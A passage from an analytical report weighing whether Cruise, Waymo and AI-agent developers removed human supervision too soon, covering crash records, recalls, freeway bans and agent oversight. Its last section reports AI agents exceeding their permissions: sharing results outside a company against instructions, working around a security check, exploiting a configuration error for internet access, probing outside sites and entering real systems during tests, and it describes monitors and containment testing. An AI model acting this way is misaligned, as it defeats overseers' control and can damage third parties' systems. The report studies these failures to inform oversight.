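Exponent's mandate was just as narrow, leaving out Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology." Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every part of the software. Cruise published Exponent's report with large parts blacked out. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who commented on both reports for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), pointed to the redactions and to Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. He also disliked the talk of restoring trust, because a company can be trusted without being trustworthy.

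Public agencies opened wider inquiries. NHTSA's covered four incidents in which Cruise cars had hit pedestrians or come close to it, according to 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians*. Besides the October crash, another of these incidents was a collision, so Quinn Emanuel's description of the October crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury is correct only if the person in the other collision was unhurt. The DMV came closest to examining readiness. Before it would consider restoring the permits, it wanted Cruise's analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk, and proof that Cruise had tested its changes. These requests concerned the late-2023 system, not the 2021 decision, and Cruise closed without getting the permits back.

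Cruise also promised a broader safety review in November 2023 but appears not to have published one. NBC Bay Area reported that the company was still looking for a chief safety officer at the time. Koopman gives the fullest public account of the safety engineering, but he had only the two published reports to work from, and he too analyzes one crash, not the case for removing safety drivers.

### Warnings from before the crash

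The earliest warning that has become public came in May 2022, when someone claiming to be a Cruise employee wrote anonymously to the state commission. The Wall Street Journal reported on the letter that summer. The writer described a chaotic workplace and cars that regularly stalled in the street, and claimed that employees generally did not think the service was ready for the public but were afraid to admit it. Cruise answered that its cars had driven millions of miles without a life-threatening injury. The account of stalled cars is consistent with the city's complaints, but the claim about employees' opinions is one unidentified person's impression. Cars that block streets are also a different problem from cars that injure people.

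Federal records show two problems with Cruise's driving. On December 12, 2022, four days before Cruise asked the state commission to let it expand, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. On April 3, 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 300 vehicles, which could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as long buses that bend in the middle (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Cruise had installed a fix on March 25 and knew of only one collision from this cause, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. The company evidently repaired faults quickly once a collision had exposed them.

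The most serious evidence is a set of internal safety assessments and chat logs that the news site The Intercept obtained and described in November 2023 but did not publish in full. According to these materials, Cruise was worried that its cars might drive too fast near children. In one assessment, staff wrote that they "can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), human workers compensated by identifying children the software had missed.

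Cruise's spokesman, Erik Moser, said that The Intercept was "misrepresenting" its practices, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*. The company said that its software did detect children and only failed to classify them as children, a category it treats as especially unpredictable. A car that detects a small pedestrian will normally avoid her, but unless it identifies her as a child, it may not allow for her suddenly running into the road. Cruise also said that its cars had beaten a human benchmark in simulated and closed-course tests of such scenarios before any driverless deployment. In the summer of 2023, it said, it had estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision per 300 million miles, but it published neither the tests nor the calculation.

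The Intercept also reported that Cruise had known for "well over a year" that its cars had trouble detecting large holes in the road, including construction pits with workers in them. Cruise estimated that, at its fleet size at the time, one of its cars would drive into an empty pit about once a year and into an occupied one about every four years. If the fleet was driving roughly five million miles a year, the second estimate comes to one occupied pit per 20 million miles. The Intercept's timing puts the discovery in 2022 or earlier, so Cruise probably knew of the problem while it was expanding across the city.

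The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the operation, reported the same month that Cruise's staff intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. It also reported that the company employed 1.5 workers per vehicle. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both figures can be right, because the first measures how often the cars got help and the second measures the share of time they spent getting it. At an average of 10 mph, a car would take 15 to 30 minutes to drive 2.5 to 5 miles, so assistance 3 percent of the time would mean 27 to 54 seconds of help per intervention.

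Because the cars requested help often, every expansion required more remote staff. Frequent requests do not necessarily mean that a car is dangerous, since a cautious system may ask for help before it needs it. But remote help gave no protection in October, when the software did not detect that it needed help.

A comparison with human drivers, published shortly before the crash, was evidence in Cruise's favor. Over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and 74 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech helped develop the human benchmark. The comparison is decent evidence that the cars had fewer minor crashes, but it shows little about severe ones because a million miles is too short a distance. At the human crash rate in Waymo's San Francisco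 benchmark, there would be a 68 percent chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash.

### How often the fault would have recurred

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2, 2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before filing it, the company had spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating comparable situations. The range describes the system before the repair, as the wording quoted in Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* explicitly states.

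Under the formula for the probability of detecting a rare fault, Cruise had a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one such collision in five million miles, and a 0.6 to 6 percent chance in its first 600,000 driverless miles. Cruise would therefore probably have had a clean record at the end of 2022 whether or not the fault existed.

Cruise made the estimate itself and did not say whether it took the October crash into account. If it did not, the crash is evidence for the more dangerous end of the range, because one such collision in five million miles is about six times as likely at a rate of one per 10 million miles as at one per 100 million.

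The recall covered driverless software with the collision detection subsystem dating from October 26, 2021, to October 26, 2023, and the service had opened in September 2021. The fault may therefore have been present almost from the start, in which case the system was already unsafe in this respect around the time Cruise removed its safety drivers. Cruise could have checked this by replaying the crash through its 2021 software, but has not reported doing so.

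### Was the removal premature?

The record is not enough to show whether the cars were too dangerous, since a single severe crash is weak evidence about the rate of such crashes. Cruise's own figures for its known faults allow a rough estimate. At the pessimistic end, the collision fault adds 0.1 serious events per million miles, occupied pits about 0.05, and collisions with children 0.003, for a total of about 0.15. That is well under the San Francisco benchmark of 0.39 for human drivers, and not every such event would have caused a serious injury. But the total leaves out ordinary crashes and faults that Cruise had not found, and it relies entirely on the company's estimates. Anyone who thinks a robotaxi should be several times safer than the average driver has better grounds to call the removal premature because of risk, since the known faults alone could account for much of the risk that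 standard allows.

The evidence that Cruise acted prematurely is stronger for its 2022 and 2023 expansions than for its first removal of safety drivers in 2021. Apart from the company's later claim about its tests with children, no document from around the first removal has become public, so that decision cannot fairly be called premature on the evidence. If The Intercept's account is accurate, Cruise later extended its service across a city full of roadworks while it expected one of its cars to drive into a pit with people in it every few years. It could have fixed the problem first or kept the cars off streets with open excavations. Its mileage was also too low to show that its cars matched human drivers on serious injuries. Even five million miles without one would have ruled out only rates above 0.6 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate in San Francisco.

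The collision fault is a separate case because it came to light only through the crash. Nothing public shows that anyone at Cruise had raised it before, and staff told Quinn Emanuel's lawyers that expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact was an "insane hypothetical". A reviewer wary of hindsight bias should probably accept that nobody would have predicted the Nissan's part in the crash. But even without predicting that, Cruise had to decide whether a car that had just hit something could drive on before a person had looked, and it could have tested its answer with a dummy lying low in front of the bumper. Cruise had a reason for its choice, since a stopped car is a hazard and the city was already complaining about stalled ones. Letting the car decide within a twentieth of a second was still a poor choice, and Cruise could have recognized that in 2021.

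The public record contains almost nothing about Cruise's own criteria for readiness. General Motors told investors in January 2023 that the goal was to deliver self-driving services as soon as possible, with safety as the "gating metric", but neither company published a safety threshold that would have stopped deployment. The anonymous letter suggests that staff were less confident than the company admitted, but it doesn't show that Cruise missed a criterion. Quinn Emanuel had access to documents that could have shown whether Cruise met its criteria, but nobody had asked it to examine that question.

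The collision fault partly supports RAND's argument for an early start, because more supervised driving might never have exposed it. A safety driver would probably have stopped the car before the pullover had gone far, and engineers might have classified the incident as a crash caused by someone else. But RAND's argument does not support growing eightfold in ten months. At five million miles a year, Cruise's estimate implies one such collision every 2 to 20 years. At 50 million miles a year, it implies one every two and a half months to two years. Slower growth would have limited the harm from faults that nobody had found yet, and the August cut had just shown Cruise that its regulator had little patience left. On October 23, the day before the suspension, a Cruise vice president was still trying to find out why the DMV had not answered the company's request for a larger fleet.

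## Waymo: the reversals of 2018 and 2026 and the record between them

Cruise never got its driverless permits back, while Waymo grew into the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Waymo's freeway withdrawals of 2026 disprove the common claim that it has never had to put a driver back. A report about its first driverless cars in Arizona had already made that claim doubtful.

### Chandler, 2017 to 2020

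In October 2017 Waymo began running some of its minivans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, announced this in November. Most of these cars still carried a Waymo employee, who sat in the back, out of reach of the steering wheel and pedals.

In November 2018 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Waymo had put drivers back behind the wheel. The next month Waymo opened its public taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs with a trained person in the driver's seat. That is consistent with the report but doesn't confirm it, since Waymo may have always planned to open the service with safety drivers.

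If the report is right, Waymo did reverse a removal. The cars of October 2017 had no safety driver, because an employee in the back seat cannot take over, so putting a person at the wheel a year later was a reinstatement. The reversal was small, since few cars were involved and an employee had mostly been on board anyway. The main change was that the employee now sat in the driver's seat and could take control. The reason is also unclear. Waymo may simply have become more careful after March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, next to Chandler, or its engineers may have found that the minivans were not ready. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether the 2017 removal was premature.

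Driverless rides came back gradually. In October 2019 Waymo told some Phoenix customers that cars without drivers were on the way, and a small group of riders who had signed confidentiality agreements took driverless trips over the following months. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. According to safety data it published that month, its cars had covered only 65,000 miles without a driver from the start of 2019 to September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019 alone.

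Anyone who dates Waymo's removal of safety drivers to 2017 therefore credits the company with three years of driverless experience that it mostly didn't have. The 2020 opening is more comparable to what Cruise did in 2021, and some of the evidence behind it is public. Waymo reported 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects over those miles. Of these, 18 happened, and in the other 29 the operator took over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have hit something or been hit. Simulation is an imperfect way to find out what a car would have done alone, because it has to assume how everyone else would have reacted, but Waymo was at least trying to answer the right question before it opened the service to the public.

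### Onto the freeways and off again

Waymo's cars had long driven on freeways with safety drivers. They first did so without one in Phoenix in 2024, with employees as riders, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* dates freeway service in three metropolitan areas to November 2025. The table continues from there, and its spring and summer dates come mainly from Waymo's filings with NHTSA.

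| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo or the California DMV decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | Waymo starts freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | From April 20, Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
| May 2026 | | Waymo adds freeway service in Miami |
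| May 18 | Seven entries into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | On May 19, Waymo restricts freeway driving again until it has found and dealt with the causes |
| June 8 to 17 | | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles and files it |
| June 16 to 29 | | Waymo installs new software and begins to resume freeway driving on June 25 |
| September | | Waymo adds freeway service in Austin |
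| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | |
| November 9 | Three more | |
| November 11 | | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| By November 17 | | Waymo stops driverless freeway trips in its other markets too |
| November 19 | | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles |

The spring entries involved different mistakes. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off the next lane. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A system that treats a slow truck as the greater danger may move into a closed lane because closed lanes are usually empty.

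At least one of the cars that did this in May had passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and that the car sped up. The police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighborhood.

The press generally counts two withdrawals in 2026, in May and in November. Waymo's own chronology also includes restrictions in April, without giving their extent, so Waymo knew about the problem before it extended freeway service to Miami. The operational changes it made after the Phoenix events did not prevent the seven Bay Area entries.

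The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo gave NHTSA June 25 as the date of the return to service, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as just starting on July 29. Waymo probably brought the cars back in stages, and some of the early trips may have had no paying riders.

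The state did not have to approve the new software before the cars returned. Waymo noted in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 14, 2026) that, apart from the geographic areas, the description of its domain had not changed since the DMV approved it in March 2025. That approval covered where and under what conditions the cars could drive, and it stayed in force while Waymo replaced the software that had failed.

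### Matching the November dates

The DMV based its ban on two incidents. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three robotaxis entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and on November 6 another tried to get past highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The second recall instead lists the eight incidents up to November 6 and the three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

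The three cars of November 5 are probably among the eight, counted as either three incidents or one. The car on Interstate 280 may be there too, since it briefly drove on the shoulder, or Waymo may have left it out because it passed police vehicles without entering a closed lane. The three incidents of November 9 are separate from the three cars of November 5, although the numbers match, and the DMV did not mention them in its public statement. The DMV's statement covers only California, while the recall covers the whole country, so some of the October incidents may have happened in Arizona, Florida or Texas. No public account matches the two lists incident by incident.

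The break in Waymo's list matters because the company appears to have tightened its freeway restrictions on November 6. If so, the incidents three days later happened under the tighter rules, which is worse for Waymo than anything in the DMV's statement. The eleven incidents in about six weeks followed a recall for the same kind of failure, so it is hard to accept Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents", which Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

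The DMV's order bars driverless operation and testing on California freeways, and Waymo voluntarily stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Its freeway tests again have specialists at the wheel (WFTV, 2026), and paying riders are back on surface streets, so this is a reversal under any definition. To end the ban, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By November 30, it had no software remedy for the second recall and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure. That recall covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

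### Why a failure after a fix counts for more

Before the first freeway release, Waymo had to consider many dangers, including merging trucks, debris, stopped cars, motorcycles between lanes, sudden fog and closed lanes. A reviewer who learned in April that the cars had driven into a construction zone could reasonably think that Waymo had tested well overall and been unlucky with one danger. The June release had a much narrower purpose, and Waymo had 13 recorded failures to study and could stage closures on a test track or replay the real ones in simulation. If the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, the tests were too few, too unlike real closures or too easy to pass.

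Some invented numbers illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose that before each release goes into service, a reviewer gives it a 75 percent chance of being acceptable. Over a few months, an unacceptable release would produce closed-lane entries on an average of four dates. An acceptable first release might still produce them on 1.5 dates, because nobody had singled out that fault yet. An acceptable second release should produce them on fewer, say 0.5, because Waymo had designed it to prevent such entries.

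In the spring, the entries fell on three dates. By the Poisson formula, the chance of three or more such dates is 19 percent if the first release was acceptable and 76 percent if it was not, so the reviewer's estimate that it was acceptable falls from 75 percent to 43 percent. The autumn incidents also fell on at least three dates, if incidents occurred on October 1 and November 6. The chance of that is 1.4 percent if the second release was acceptable, so the reviewer's estimate for that release falls from 75 percent to about 5 percent.

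Waymo could answer that its cars probably drove more on freeways in the autumn, since it had added cities and vehicles. If they drove twice as far, the expected number of dates doubles for both kinds of release, and the estimate falls to 20 percent instead of 5, which is still much lower than for the first release. Waymo could also say that the autumn failures were new. The Straits Times reported that Waymo attributed them to "unusual circumstances", and the software may well have fixed the exact errors of April and May. The second answer is better, but it depends on defining the problem narrowly. Waymo needed a fix that kept its cars out of closed lanes in general, not only at the closures it had already recorded.

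The June software may have made a difference even though the raw counts are similar. The 13 entries in the spring came after about six months of freeway service, and the 11 in the autumn after about four and a half. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so it is unclear whether the rate per mile rose or fell.

### The school-bus remedy

Waymo had already faced a dispute over the remedy for a fault on surface streets. Its school-bus recall is the best-documented case of a fault introduced long after safety drivers were removed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long contained features that kept the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus that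 had its stop arm out as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

Waymo installed this release across the fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee, an internal group that decides on urgent measures, approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and every car had it by November 17. The cars kept running without drivers throughout. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody reported a collision.

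This is relevant to how Waymo tests updates but hardly relevant to whether it removed its drivers too soon in 2020, since the behavior did not exist then. The filing for the first freeway recall, however, does not tie the fault to any release and covers vehicles built as early as March 2022, so the cars may have handled closures badly from their first driverless freeway trip. But the March 2022 date may just be when Waymo built the oldest recalled vehicle.

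Of the 19 violations the Austin school district counted, at least five came after Waymo had told the district about the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which took almost two weeks to reach the whole fleet. That delay is a weaker explanation for the violations in NHTSA's November 2026 query, which covers almost a year after the update, because most of them happened in that period.

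"Most" can mislead here, though, because the faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks, and roughly 37 school weeks have passed since the repair. Even if the repair had cut the weekly rate of violations by 70 percent, there would be about 11 afterward for every 9 before, without allowing for the growth of the fleet. The repair may therefore have helped a lot and still have fallen short. NHTSA needs the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which Waymo should be able to calculate from its records.

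The freeway remedy failed, and the school-bus remedy may have failed in a similar way. In both cases Waymo found a specific cause, repaired it and declared the matter closed, and then similar failures appeared. The freeway case is more serious because Waymo had already taken the cars off the road and needed a reason to put them back, whereas with the school buses it only had to decide whether to stop operating. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board, a separate body that rules on recalls, looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

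### The surface-street record

Waymo's cars have had many failures on surface streets besides those involving school buses. In January 2026 one struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened inquiries. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. The pause could count as another reversal, since driverless operation stopped in places where Waymo had removed safety drivers. It was closer to a weather closure than to a withdrawal, but the cars' handling of the weather caused it. NHTSA records show that Waymo had already applied an interim remedy to all the affected vehicles when it filed the flood recall that month.

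Such incidents are compatible with a very good injury record. At the benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo reported through June 2026. A 95 percent reduction would leave about three. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. This check is rough because the mileage total may include some freeway miles that the benchmark excludes, but chance alone cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

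The claim has also held up as the mileage grew. In late 2025, BGR reported that Waymo had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury. By November 2026, Potter put the reductions at 95 and 82 percent. If the early results had been luck, the reductions would normally have shrunk with more miles.

Waymo compares its own crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. It counts its own, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with automated vehicles. For human drivers, it divides the crashes police recorded by estimates of the miles people drove, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. People report a smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies must, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of them go unreported.

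The correction for unreported crashes favors Waymo. Without it, the human rate falls to 68 percent of the one Waymo uses, and the 82 percent reduction becomes about 74 percent, so the conclusion still holds. The correction matters less for serious injuries, because people rarely leave a crash with broken bones unreported.

Critics object more convincingly that Waymo's own staff carried out most of the comparisons and that the public has to trust the company for its mileage. The human average is also a low standard, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re partly answered these objections in a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles, which used liability claims instead of police reports and compared Waymo with drivers of recent car models as well as with drivers in general. Against the newer cars, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90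 percent fewer injury claims. Swiss Re supplied the human data, which makes the study more independent than Waymo's own papers, but Waymo employees co-wrote it, and the injury comparison rested on only two claims against Waymo.

Deaths remain an open question, as Koopman has long argued. Injury and fatal crashes have somewhat different causes, so a system could prevent most injury crashes and still have a rare fault that kills. Before October 2023, Cruise also had far fewer minor crashes than human drivers. Waymo has driven over 50 times as far as Cruise had by then, so an unknown fault as frequent as Cruise's is much less likely, but a rarer one is still possible.

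In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

Waymo's record on city streets is weak evidence of its safety on freeways. Human drivers crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, and Waymo has published no comparison with human freeway drivers. None of the 24 closed-lane entries in the two recalls led to a collision, but by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a chance of up to about one in eight that the next entry ends in a crash, at freeway speed and among people working on foot. The entries were clustered, so the true uncertainty is larger.

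### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more than most of its rivals about how it decides that software is ready. In 2025 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company set out twelve criteria for approving a release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Some cover engineering, such as the safety of the system's design and its protection against hackers. Others cover how the car is likely to drive, including its estimated crash rate, how well it avoids collisions in staged and simulated conflicts, whether it obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how much it holds up traffic. In the collision tests, Waymo compares its software with a computer model of a sober, attentive driver. The remaining criteria cover risk management and monitoring the cars after release.

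The criteria describe the kinds of evidence Waymo wants, but the company does not publish the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the June release met them all or whether Waymo approved it with a known weakness.

The freeway events suggest where such a system can go wrong. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million freeway miles a year and enters closed lanes 24 times, and 2 percent of the entries end in a serious crash. That adds about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, a twentieth of the human benchmark on surface streets. A release could pass a criterion for predicted crashes even though its cars drove toward road crews twice a month. Only the criterion on traffic rules, or a specific test of closures, would stop it. Either Waymo tested too few closures to see the problem, in which case better testing would have been enough, or its standard allowed more entries than the DMV was willing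 to accept, in which case the criteria would need to change.

Waymo's monitoring after release worked better in the spring than in the autumn. The Field Safety Committee began its review the day after the five entries on April 19 and restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries on May 18. In the autumn, the fault was already known, but incidents began on October 1 and continued for five weeks before the November restrictions. Waymo may have judged each incident separately and explained each differently. Organizations get used to danger this way, and the earlier recall should have made the committee quicker to see a pattern.

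### Three decisions to judge

Waymo's 2020 removal of safety drivers on surface streets looks sound. The company had driven millions of supervised miles in a small, sunny area, published what had gone wrong, and expanded over several years. Since then, its cars are very unlikely to have been more dangerous than human drivers on average. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, according to a paper for the California State Assembly, about twelve times what Cruise had driven when it stopped. This record is evidence for the later software, not for the version that carried the first public riders, whose 65,000 driverless miles were far too few to measure the rate of serious crashes. But no known fault dates from that removal, and the later failures came from a software update, floods and a power outage. The removal has held up, though that has depended on Waymo fixing each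 new problem on streets where a stopped car is mostly a nuisance.

The first freeway release was probably premature given the evidence Waymo had, at least for hours when crews close lanes. Hindsight makes this seem more obvious than it was, and Waymo had carried employees on freeways for over a year before it admitted the public. But roadwork is among the most predictable things on a freeway, and the Phoenix closures had been planned. Waymo could have obtained the schedules and routed its cars around them, which is more or less what it did after the recall. Whether the risk was too high to justify the release can't be settled without the freeway mileage. The decision to open freeway service in Miami after April 19 was weaker, because Waymo by then knew of six entries. Keeping the cars off freeways for a few more weeks would have lost Waymo some rides but exposed no one to harm.

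The second freeway release was premature on the evidence. It had to solve one problem, and checking the fix would have taken little effort. Waymo had 37 days between pulling the cars off on May 19 and sending the first ones back. If 100 cars with specialists at the wheel had each passed two closures a night, they would have met 3,000 in 15 nights. Without a failure, that would be enough by the rule of three to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Many cars would have passed the same closures, so Waymo would have needed to spread them over several cities or take longer. Waymo has not published its tests, so it may have done something similar, but what happened in the autumn makes it unlikely that the tests resembled real closures closely enough.

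RAND's argument for starting early gives little support to either freeway release. Riders could have kept using surface streets while specialists collected examples of the closures Waymo needed to learn from. Waymo had a commercial reason to hurry. Koopman told The New York Times that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports, which he called "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock", WFTV reported. No public evidence shows that this decided the date. But it meant Waymo was not a neutral judge of its own remedy, so someone outside the company should have looked at the test results before June 25.

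## Rolling back the autonomy of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching websites or sending messages. Its mistakes can delete data or harm other people's computers, so developers usually start by having a person check its actions. Companies and users have been dropping some of these checks, and in 2026 several companies had to restore checks or pause the work. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue that agents should gain autonomy gradually through progressive validation, as self-driving cars do. This parallel can help a company decide when to remove supervision, but it is less useful for judging that decision afterward because an agent's record is harder to interpret than a car's.

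### What stands in for the safety driver

People supervise agents in four main ways, and companies often combine them.

| Form of oversight | How it works | What removing it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept or refuse it | The agent acts at once, and people learn of a mistake afterward |
| Review before changes take effect | The agent works on a copy, and a person reads the result before it goes live | Mistakes reach customers directly |
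| Live monitoring | A person or a second program follows the work and can interrupt it | Nobody can stop a long task halfway |
| Limits on access | The agent works in a closed environment, or with only the permissions its task needs | A mistake can spread to other systems |

Live monitoring of an agent is the safeguard closest to a safety driver. Approving each action is more like riding in a car that needs approval before every turn. Access limits work like an operational design domain because they determine where the agent can do damage. The equivalent of removing a safety driver is deciding to let a particular model do particular tasks, with particular permissions, without one of these safeguards. A rollback restores the safeguard, narrows the permissions or suspends the work.

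Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each action. On August 14, 2026, the company replaced this default for new sessions on most subscription plans with an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 percent of the prompts. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

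In that study, human approval added almost nothing to the check. The check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 943. These are the vendor's own figures. The testers had no code of their own to lose, but even real developers who were three times as vigilant would catch only about 41 percent of the commands.

Rolling back an agent's autonomy doesn't always make it safer. Returning a safety driver to a car nearly always adds protection, but restoring an agent's approval prompts could reduce it if users click through them and lose the automated check at the same time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

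Monitoring described as live sometimes lags behind the agent's work. OpenAI reviews the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. By then, a reviewer can limit any damage and learn from it, but can't take over as a safety driver would.

### How users widen an agent's autonomy

Users also remove supervision on their own, usually a little at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes Claude Code sessions, with samples of 500,000 for some questions, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

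Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but The Decoder stressed that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). The study reports approvals and interruptions as separate averages, so it doesn't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt.

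The people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while those who had bad experiences may have left. The averages also don't show whether anyone went back to manual approval after an unpleasant surprise, so the study provides little evidence about how users narrow an agent's autonomy.

Anthropic concludes more broadly that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But success rates measure how often the agent finishes the job, so they are weak evidence about rare, serious harm, just as a robotaxi's completed trips are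 weak evidence about its fatal crashes.

### Rollbacks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon

OpenAI gave some employees access to a new model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused that access after the model took unauthorized actions. In one case the model published results outside the company, although its user had told it to share them only internally, and in another it worked around a security check. Earlier models had tended to give up at such limits, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI did not date the pause, but it had begun restoring access several weeks before it described the episode on July 20.

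OpenAI restored limited access to the model after adding safeguards. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

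OpenAI published no counts, and one of the misses is hard to call minor. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the system where it was working, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have given this miss a low rating because the damage would have stayed on one system. If it did so because no damage occurred, the rating reflects outcome bias.

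In a second rollback, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months, after one in July over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI first had teams of agents attack its containment and repaired the flaws they found.

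Anthropic's rollbacks followed a similar discovery. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so that the tests could measure what they were capable of, and an outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company then stopped and how it started again:

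- Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until partners agreed to a set of practices. These include checking the isolation of the environment before every test, stating in each prompt what is off limits, and monitoring in real time.
- It briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests, which resumed with stronger isolation and an automated monitor that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person.
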